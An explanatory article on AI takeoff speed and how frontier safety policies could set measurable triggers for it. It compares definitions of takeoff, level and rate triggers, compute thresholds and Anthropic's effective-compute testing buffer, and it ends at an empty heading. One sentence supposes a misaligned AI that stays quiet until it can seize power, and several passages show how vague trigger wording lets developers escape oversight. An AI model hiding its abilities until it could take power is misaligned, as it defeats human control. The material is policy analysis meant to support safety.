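# Turning AI takeoff speed into measurable triggers for frontier safety policies

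## What is takeoff speed, and what would it mean for a safety policy to act on it?

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence (AI) moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers measure it by the computing power that goes into AI models, the share of AI research that AI does, jumps in test scores, or economic growth, and these measures can't be converted into one another. The choice of measure matters because AI companies have promised to take particular safety precautions once their models cross a measured threshold.

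Concern about takeoff speed centres on a feedback loop. Companies already use AI models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If that generation does the work better, the one after it may arrive sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort yields a more capable model. Any stage can be weak. For instance, extra labour achieves little if every experiment has to wait for scarce computers. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that it might happen before most institutions are ready.

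Some economic models predict that many years of AI progress at the current rate would happen within months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) estimated that the top research teams have a few hundred people each, and that an AI able to do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers.

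Safety work, meanwhile, takes calendar time. Suppose a company needs six months to test a new model and secure it against theft. At the ordinary pace, the newest model is six months ahead of the tested one when the work ends. If progress is four times faster, the gap equals two years of ordinary progress. Regulators work more slowly than test teams, so they fall even further behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also argued that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

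### Frontier safety policies and the if-then form

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules on what it will do when its models reach stated levels of danger. The idea dates from 2023, when METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* described a document stating what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities outstripped its safety procedures.

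Sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework. The policies change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them since February 2026.

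Most of these documents share an if-then form. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In an example from a Carnegie Endowment primer (2024), the capability is advising a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract that advice, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

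People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can sign the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. The weakness is enforcement. METR warned at the outset that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks, and the Carnegie Endowment primer likewise looks to outside auditors and eventually to regulation.

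Such a policy is also hard to apply to takeoff speed, because it depends on whether *a model* has some capability. Speed is a property of a series of models over time, so no test of a single model can reveal it.

### What there is to measure

An indicator is an observable quantity used as evidence of takeoff speed. A trigger is an indicator plus a level at which someone must act. Safety policies usually call that level a threshold, and developers set it in advance so that they do not have to improvise once a dangerous model is running. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes thresholds on computing power, estimated risk, capabilities and harmful outcomes, and finds that capability thresholds are the most common. Risk thresholds would be the most direct, but AI has no accident records comparable to those aviation regulators use to estimate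 risk.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is easy to count but is an imperfect guide to danger, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, because better algorithms let developers build high-risk systems with less compute.

Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, with algorithms twice as efficient as those of the reference year, counts as 2 × 10²⁶. Somebody has to estimate the gain, so effective compute can't simply be counted.

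A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes this procedure. A stricter version uses an 80% chance of success.

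Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI help than without it. It differs from the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve when AI helps with the research. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI speeds up only that half, their total output can at most double, however fast the coding becomes. This limit came up in discussion of an analysis by METR's Kwa.

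### Levels and rates

Karnofsky's proposed trigger for AI research shows two ways of writing an "if". On the first wording, the trigger is an AI that can do all the tasks of a top company's main research teams, or the equivalent, at similar total cost. On the second, it is an AI that by any mechanism leads to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress compared with the pace of 2022–2024. The first is a trigger on a level of ability and the second a trigger on a rate. In symbols, with C(t) for the measured capability at time t, a level trigger fires when

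C(t) ≥ L

and a rate trigger fires when

[C(t) − C(t − w)] / w ≥ k × r₀

where L is the chosen level of ability, w the period over which one measures, r₀ the baseline (the past or expected rate of progress) and k the multiple that counts as too fast.

Testers can check the level trigger on one model without any historical data, but it may fire late. An AI might greatly speed up progress by doing most of a research team's work, some of it far better than people do, while still failing at the rest. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for substantial acceleration before the full level is reached. The rate trigger fires in such a case, whatever mix of skills produced the acceleration. However, it does not fire if models improve at exactly the baseline pace, even if they pass human ability in every field.

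Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Suppose a time horizon doubles every six months, from one hour to two, four and then eight. The pace is constant when measured in doublings, but the hours gained double each half-year, so a trigger set at double the previous pace in hours would fire every time. Doublings are usually the sensible measure for a quantity that grows exponentially, but the drafters of a rule have to specify which measure they mean.

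### Early signs, late signs and tests that can only reassure

A leading indicator changes before AI progress accelerates, and a lagging indicator changes only afterward. If AI agents start to finish research tasks that used to take an engineer a week, progress may speed up some months later, or something else may hold the research up. A run of unusually large gains in test scores is much firmer evidence of acceleration, but by then the stronger models already exist. Karnofsky suggested one test of each kind for AI research: testing models on tasks from AI researchers' real workflows, and tracking general AI performance for signs of acceleration.

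Many tests of dangerous abilities are rule-out tests. They are designed to be strictly easier than the ability people fear, so failing one shows that a model lacks that ability, while passing proves little. For example, an AI that could replace a research team could surely repair a broken training script, so a model that cannot repair the script cannot replace the team. A model that does repair it may still be bad at deciding what to train, and it may have relied on memory of similar problems in its training data. A failure counts only if the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model, since other prompts, extra training or better tools might have changed the result.

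Such tests were the usual kind in 2024, when their results could still be reassuring. Once models pass them, the results are neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for key decisions. If a model does well on those, developers have no practical way left to show that it is safe. He thought they should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act on that assumption. By November 2026 the problem had spread to measuring AI research ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

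A policy can allow for weak tests with a buffer, which means acting when a model seems near the dangerous level, before it is clearly there. The faster the takeoff, the less time a buffer provides. A margin that would take six months to cross at the baseline pace would take three months at double the pace, and if a developer tests every six months, its models could cross the whole margin between two rounds of tests.

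### The seven parts of a trigger

In June 2026, Anthropic wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). To make this aim binding, a policy would have to specify seven details. An invented trigger, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, might specify them as follows. It uses a capability index, which is a single score for each model, calculated statistically from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests).

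| Part | Invented trigger |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Index score of the developer's best model, released or not |
| Baseline | 10 points a year, the average pace of 2023 and 2024 |
| Level | Twice the baseline: 20 points a year |
| Time window | The last six months, recalculated monthly |
| Attribution rule | AI doing AI research accounts for at least half of the gain above baseline |
| Who decides | An outside evaluator with access to internal records |
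| Required action | Within 14 days, the developer stops training stronger models until its security passes a named standard |

Without the words "released or not", a company could double its pace in private without changing the index. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone were still consistent with a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that Anthropic's internal models ruled this out.

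A flaw in the baseline can be harder to notice. Suppose the drafters write "the previous year" instead of fixing 2023 and 2024, and the pace grows by half each year, from 10 points to 15, 22.5 and 33.75. Progress becomes more than three times as fast as at the start, but the trigger never fires because no year is twice as fast as the one before. The choice of a fixed period also matters. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration in several capability measures that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so later progress looks faster against a baseline from before that change than against one from after it.

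If the level is described only by a word such as "dramatic", one reader may think 1.6 times the old pace qualifies and another may think it takes three times. A company that would have to stop training has a reason to prefer the higher figure.

A longer time window delays detection, while a shorter one raises the risk of false alarms. If the pace suddenly jumps from the baseline to s times the baseline, the average over a window of w months reaches k times the baseline after w(k − 1)/(s − 1) months, provided s is at least k. With the invented trigger's six-month window, a doubling of the pace is therefore detected only after six months, during which the developer has made a year's worth of ordinary progress. A tripling is detected after three months. A one-month window would shorten the delay, but a single release that adds 5 points would then register as 60 points a year, six times the baseline.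 If the trigger doesn't specify a window, each side can choose the period that supports its position.

Attribution means deciding how much of an acceleration came from AI doing AI research and how much from staff, compute or human ideas. Davidson thinks part of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier to make, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Without a rule for attribution, a developer can credit any acceleration to its new data centre and carry on. There is a decent case for dropping the attribution requirement, since testers lose the same amount of time whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will feed on itself. Drafters have to choose whether to keep the requirement. Karnofsky's "by any mechanism" does not settle this, because it leaves open *how* AI speeds up progress but still requires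 that AI be the cause.

It matters who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, because competent people read the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside judge also needs access to the company's records, and the public needs some way to check the judge's conclusions. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

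If the policy doesn't specify a required action, the developer has at most something to announce when the trigger is met. A vague action, such as "review safeguards", is nearly as bad. If the action is strict, everyone at the company has a reason to dispute the six entries above it in the table, since a security standard that takes a year to meet would mean the hypothetical trigger halts training for a year. Drafters may also add an escape clause. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes one that lets a developer drop its commitments if a rival that has made none is close to building more capable models. The duty to stop then depends on a competitor's progress, which the developer must judge from outside, and a rival is likely to be close when the whole industry is accelerating.

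## How do the main definitions of takeoff speed differ?

Someone who predicts a slow takeoff may mean that it will last for decades, that a record economic boom will come first, or only that no single model will leap far ahead of the one before. The definitions differ mostly because researchers framed them to settle different disputes.

### From human level to superintelligence

Later authors often start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The clock starts when the most capable AI system roughly matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and technology available in developed countries. It stops at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intelligence of contemporary humanity. Bostrom pinned the human standard to 2014, so it doesn't rise if people become more capable in the meantime. A takeoff is slow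 if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. (Three weeks falls between two classes, but the scheme was only meant to be rough.)

Bostrom wanted to know how much people could do in response to a takeoff. In a slow takeoff, governments have time to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. In a moderate one, they can use the institutions and security systems they already have but can't build new ones. In a fast one, they can rely only on preparations they have already made. News of a slow takeoff would get out, but a small group of insiders might keep a moderate one secret.

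Both ends of the interval are hard to identify. The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, and this is partly because AI skills are uneven. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can). Someone who dates the start of takeoff to when AI reaches human level on average will therefore report a longer takeoff than someone who dates it to when AI reaches human level in every skill.

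### From 20% of tasks to 100%

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses an earlier starting point. It measures takeoff from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate all of them. "Readily" means that a firm could make the switch profitably with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Davidson put the value of that first 20% at about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for human labour.

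Davidson wanted a quantity that a mathematical model could forecast. His model assumes that AI needs a certain amount of effective compute to do each percentage of tasks, and his best guess was that 100% needs 10,000 times as much as 20%. The model then estimates how long developers would take to get from 20% to 100%, accounting for the help they get from AI along the way. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that this interval would be under one year, 50% under three and 80% under ten. He warned that further evidence could easily change these numbers. When he counted only the tasks in AI research, the chance of an interval under three years fell to about 30%. He expected AI to take over research tasks sooner than tasks in the wider economy, so the research interval would start earlier.

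Davidson's takeoff period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, because AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional is about human level. Davidson estimated the time from there to superintelligence separately, and thought it would probably be less than a year unless people chose to go slower. A "three-year takeoff" in Davidson's sense and a "moderate takeoff" in Bostrom's therefore describe different periods, and either could be short while the other is long.

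His definition also concerns what AI *could* do, whether or not anyone uses it. Davidson calls the speed at which AI abilities improve around human level "capabilities takeoff", and the speed at which AI's effect on some part of the world grows "impact takeoff". He guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but that its actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Adoption would be slower because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and organisations resist being replaced, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions.

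Davidson made an exception for AI research, where he expected impact to follow ability closely because the field faces less regulation and AI companies have strong reasons to use their own models. He made another exception for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. It might do little damage until it could seize power, and then have an enormous effect at once. Davidson gave roughly a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added even $3 trillion a year to the economy.

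### Doublings of world output

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on AI's impact on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. Even a "slow" takeoff would require growth unprecedented for the world as a whole. Doubling output in four years takes about 19% growth a year, whereas at 3% a year output doubles in about 23 years.

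Christiano wanted to settle what the world would look like before superintelligence. He expected slightly weaker AI to come first and to change the world almost as much, so superintelligence would arrive amid upheaval. Others imagined a world much like that of 2018 until one project suddenly pulled ahead. In Christiano's view, a slow takeoff means AI has large effects sooner. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term as confusing for this reason.

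In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the picture behind the test. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that an earlier system may contain 95% of the technology and still have less than 10% of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which share at least 95% of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expected regulation to keep many useful systems out of the economy. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling.

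Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement depends on whether a slightly less capable AI is nearly as useful. This is true of most software, which favours Christiano's view. Yudkowsky's examples show that there are exceptions, but not that AI is one of them.

The test can also classify a gradual technology as fast. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes AI that improves steadily but has no major economic effect until it is about to transform everything. A reply to that post checked the idea with arithmetic. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year begins, AI produces only about 1% as much as people. Over those four years, AI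 growth almost doubles the total and ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output grows tenfold a year, the result is reversed. The economy doubles in a year once AI produces one-eighth as much as people, because total output rises from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI had added only that eighth, so output had not doubled. The result depends on how fast AI output grows, which adoption can drive as much as ability does. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* therefore argues that anyone who uses output as a stand-in for takeoff speed should at least add caveats.

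### The pace of AI research

The progress multiplier gives a definition closer to the cause: a takeoff is fast if the multiplier climbs quickly from 1x, the unaided pace.

A comment under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* measures takeoff as the time from AI that triples the labour going into research to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete by beating them at everything, without necessarily being much smarter. The commenter preferred to define takeoff by AI's abilities and to leave predictions about its effect on the world out of the definition.

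Tripling labour does not triple progress, because experiments are still limited by available computing power. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Calculating the multiplier also requires an estimate of how fast a company would have progressed without AI, since nobody observes that pace directly.

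Bostrom described a related threshold, the "crossover", after which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. If the contributions of AI and people add together, the crossover comes when the multiplier passes 2.

### Years of progress at once

A discontinuity is a sudden advance far above the existing trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures its size by how many years early the advance came. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now brings it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts ignored discontinuities of ten years or less, and called the rest moderate up to 100 years and large above that.

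AI Impacts wanted a base rate from other technologies to help judge whether AI would make a sudden leap. The answer affects which scenarios to plan for, because AI Impacts argues that a sudden advance is probably necessary for one party to gain a decisive lead over everyone else, or for a single deployment to settle the outcome. It found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its past trend. It had picked the 38 trends it studied because they looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps should be less common among technologies in general.

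Whether progress counts as discontinuous depends on the measure and the assumed trend. Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The tonnage of large Royal Navy ships jumped more than ten years ahead of trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876 if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential, but never if it is assumed to be hyperbolic, with a growth rate that itself rises. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls hyperbolic growth "continuous, but fast", and gives the last 10,000 years of world output as an example.

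A takeoff driven by AI research could well have that shape. If each model helps build a slightly better one slightly sooner, no single step is unusually large. AI Impacts accepts that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it might look much like one to people living through it.

### Safety work before superintelligence

*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme, argues that takeoff speed should be measured by how much useful AI safety work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than by calendar time. If human-level AI consisted of simulated people who stayed loyal to humanity, a few days might be plenty, since they could do much of the work at high speed. Better tools might also reduce the time needed, for example by making every computer scientist 100 times as effective. The post suggests counting the AI safety papers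 published in the interval or adding up human output during it, but offers both only as illustrations.

One commenter objected that nobody can predict how productive people will be in a crisis, citing production during the Second World War, and that nobody knows how much work would be enough. Both points are fair, and they make the measure unsuitable as a threshold, at least until someone can say what work remains. It is still useful for comparing two scenarios.

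### One scenario, scored by each definition

In a hypothetical scenario, AI can readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks on day zero, and the progress multiplier is 1. The multiplier rises steadily to 5 over the next six months and stays there. By the end of the third year, AI can do 100% of the tasks. World output, which had been growing by 3% a year, grows by 8%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 100% in years one to five.

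This takeoff is fast when measured by research pace. The multiplier passes 2 after about six weeks, so the crossover comes almost three years before human-level AI, whereas in Bostrom's diagram it comes afterwards. A developer who waited for human-level AI before checking whether AI was driving its own progress would check almost three years too late. The same takeoff looks slower by the commenter's milestones. Research labour triples within about three months, but AI cannot make top scientists obsolete before it can do all cognitive tasks, so the interval between those two milestones lasts at least 33 months.

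In the scenario, capabilities takeoff as Davidson defines it takes three years, which was his median forecast. The scenario gives no figures for adoption, but 60% growth in the fourth year would hardly be possible if firms needed a decade to adopt AI. The impact takeoff must therefore be much faster than he expected.

Under Christiano's test, this takeoff is slow because output more than doubles in the first four years (1.08 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 1.60, or about 2.6), before the first one-year doubling. When the multiplier reached 5, output had risen by only about 4%. If regulators kept AI out of most industries until the fifth year, growth might be 3% in each of the first four years and then 100%. The takeoff would then count as fast, even though the AI systems had improved on the same schedule.

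To classify the scenario under Bostrom's definition, we also need to know when superintelligence arrives. The takeoff is moderate if it arrives nine months after AI can do all tasks and fast if it arrives two days after, even if the first three years are the same in both cases.

There may be no discontinuity. If the unaided pace stays constant, the first six months bring 1.5 years of ordinary progress and the next two and a half years bring 12.5, for a total of 14 years of progress in three. But if a new model appears every six months, each one arrives at most two years earlier than the old trend, extended from the previous model, would predict. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off. Only someone who tested no models between day zero and the end of year three would find a jump of 11 years.

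The amount of safety work done before superintelligence depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as well as the building of stronger models. In the earlier nine-month example, if safety researchers also work five times as fast, they complete 45 months of ordinary work, which matches the progress in AI itself. If AI doesn't speed up their work, they complete only nine months of it and fall three years behind.

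The table gives the indicator that each definition suggests. Months count from day zero of the scenario.

| Definition | Indicator it suggests | How early the indicator would move |
|---|---|---|
| Research pace as a multiple of the unaided pace | Progress multiplier inside AI companies | Earliest: within weeks, reaching 5x at month 6 |
| Davidson's capabilities takeoff | Share of cognitive tasks, by value, that AI could readily do | Early: it rises from day zero, but the full duration is known only at month 36 |
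| Davidson's impact takeoff | Share of tasks that AI actually does | Usually after ability, perhaps by years; sooner within AI research |
| Discontinuity, as AI Impacts measures it | Years by which a new model's score beats the old trend | Only once the model exists and someone has tested it; never in this scenario if tests are frequent |
| Christiano's output test | Growth of world output | Late: the "slow" verdict is certain at about month 41, before any delay in publishing statistics |
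| Bostrom's calendar time | Tests against a typical adult, then against humanity's combined ability | Late: the clock starts at about month 36, and the duration is known only at superintelligence |
| Safety work before superintelligence | Safety research completed, adjusted for AI help | Late: counting starts at about month 36, though changes in researchers' productivity could show earlier |

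## Can growth in compute show that a takeoff has begun?

None of the definitions above measures takeoff in computing power, though Davidson's model uses effective compute to forecast it. Lawmakers and AI companies have still based triggers on compute, mainly because it is easy to measure.

The simplest way to measure training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the time they run. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week, as Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 10,000 of these chips for a year, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Developers can also estimate the figure in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data. They have good reason to be accurate, since large runs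 cost many millions of dollars.

Regulators can know how much compute a model's training will use before it starts, whereas test scores exist only once there is a model to test. The company that supplies the chips can check the amount without seeing the model. With the same algorithms, a developer can't cut compute without getting a weaker model, but it can choose tests on which its model does badly. The main dispute is about which training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A recital of the European Union's AI Act also counts later training, up to the model's release.

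### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), its *Data Insights* and its record of the largest data centres.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
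|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 6 months |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3x | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are far less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated gains of about 3x a year from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months (2.8x a year) and Amodei's guess of about 4x. Although similar, the three figures are not directly comparable, because the first concerns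 running models and the other two concern training them. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, now guesses 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got 60x from one way of averaging its data and 16x from another.

The range is this wide because few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores. One method picks a score and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year. Other researchers fit statistical models, but some of these assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at the same time,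 which is plainly false. Ho also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, so the term "algorithmic efficiency" may be misleading.

### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, it will need 10²⁶ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. Laws set thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so the capability would soon need less compute than even the lower threshold.

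| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (low end of Ho's interval) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3x (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50x (high end of Ho's interval) | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025. Based on trends at the time, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to spare start-ups and universities the paperwork. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest model. That would keep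 the list short, but it would cover the leading models whether they were advancing slowly or very fast.

### What the count leaves out

Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore training after pretraining made sense in 2024, when fine-tuning usually added about 1% to total training compute. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI scaled up this later stage on a smaller model. Capabilities began to improve faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but anyone tracking only training compute would have missed the change, since Epoch AI still describes training compute as following one trend since 2020.

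A model can also do harder tasks without more training compute if it uses more compute when it runs, either to reason for longer or to make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing legal thresholds and found that none imposes any duty based on this kind of compute. The omission is becoming more important. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6x.

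In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Counts of the small model's training compute usually exclude the compute used for the larger model. Distillation matters more for deciding which models a law covers than for detecting a takeoff, because it mostly reproduces existing abilities with less compute. As Epoch AI's Ho points out, distillation alone doesn't make the small model more capable than existing larger models.

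Finally, training compute is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or a million. The number of copies could determine how fast AI research goes, but adding up their compute would exaggerate their effect. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's collection, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up, coordinating and combining their work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

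### Effective compute and the 6x buffer

Effective compute corrects for some of this. To estimate it, a developer can train several models of different sizes with an old method and plot their performance against compute. If a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations performs as well as the old method would with 8 × 10²⁵, its effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the efficiency gain is 4x.

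The answer depends on how one measures performance. Test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, changes smoothly with compute but reveals little about dangerous abilities. Benchmarks can measure those abilities more directly, but scores can jump suddenly and developers can game them. Heim and Koessler conclude that effective compute is only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure behind it. The compute saved by a better algorithm also varies with scale, so a single multiplier can't describe it. In experiments that Epoch AI's Ho describes, switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶.

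The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used effective compute to schedule safety tests. The company would test a model for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests with a 6x buffer, so that a model would fail at a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. If a model only just passed, its effective compute could increase 4x before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. That margin let training continue while staff ran the tests.

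This schedule has an advantage in a takeoff because faster progress automatically brings the tests closer together. At 35x a year, Anthropic's later estimate of the average pace from 2018 to 2024, effective compute grows by 4x in about 4.7 months. At double that pace, it takes 2.3 months. But staff still need the same amount of time to run the tests. The 2025 version of the policy allowed about a month for testing and the decision that follows. That fits within the 1.5x margin at the average pace, when the margin lasts about six weeks, but not at double the pace, when it lasts about three.

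The buffer failed for a more basic reason, which was that Anthropic's methods could not predict buffers with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Predicting a buffer requires knowing how much more effective compute separates a given test score from a real ability to cause harm, which nobody had measured. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. It kept the 4x rule but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six because it had found that three left too little time for good tests.

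Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also contained a rate trigger, which would fire if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or seemed likely to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic calculated average yearly growth of about 35x by multiplying 4.2x for training compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for later training. Two years at that rate give 35², which the company rounded to 1,000x.

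If efficiency kept improving at the old rate, training compute would have to grow about 120x in a year to set off this trigger, more than chip factories could supply. If compute kept growing at 4.2x, efficiency would have to improve about 240x. So in practice the trigger depended on the efficiency estimate, which was the less certain part. With Ho's interval of 2x to 50x for all software gains, the baseline could be anywhere from 8x to 210x a year, and the threshold for "double" anywhere from about 70x to 44,000x. Some of the error cancels if the baseline and the new year are measured the same way, but Anthropic took two of its three factors from outside studies and described the third as an informal estimate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now defines doubled progress by aggregate capabilities and uses effective compute only to illustrate the idea.

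### Who is covered, and when to act

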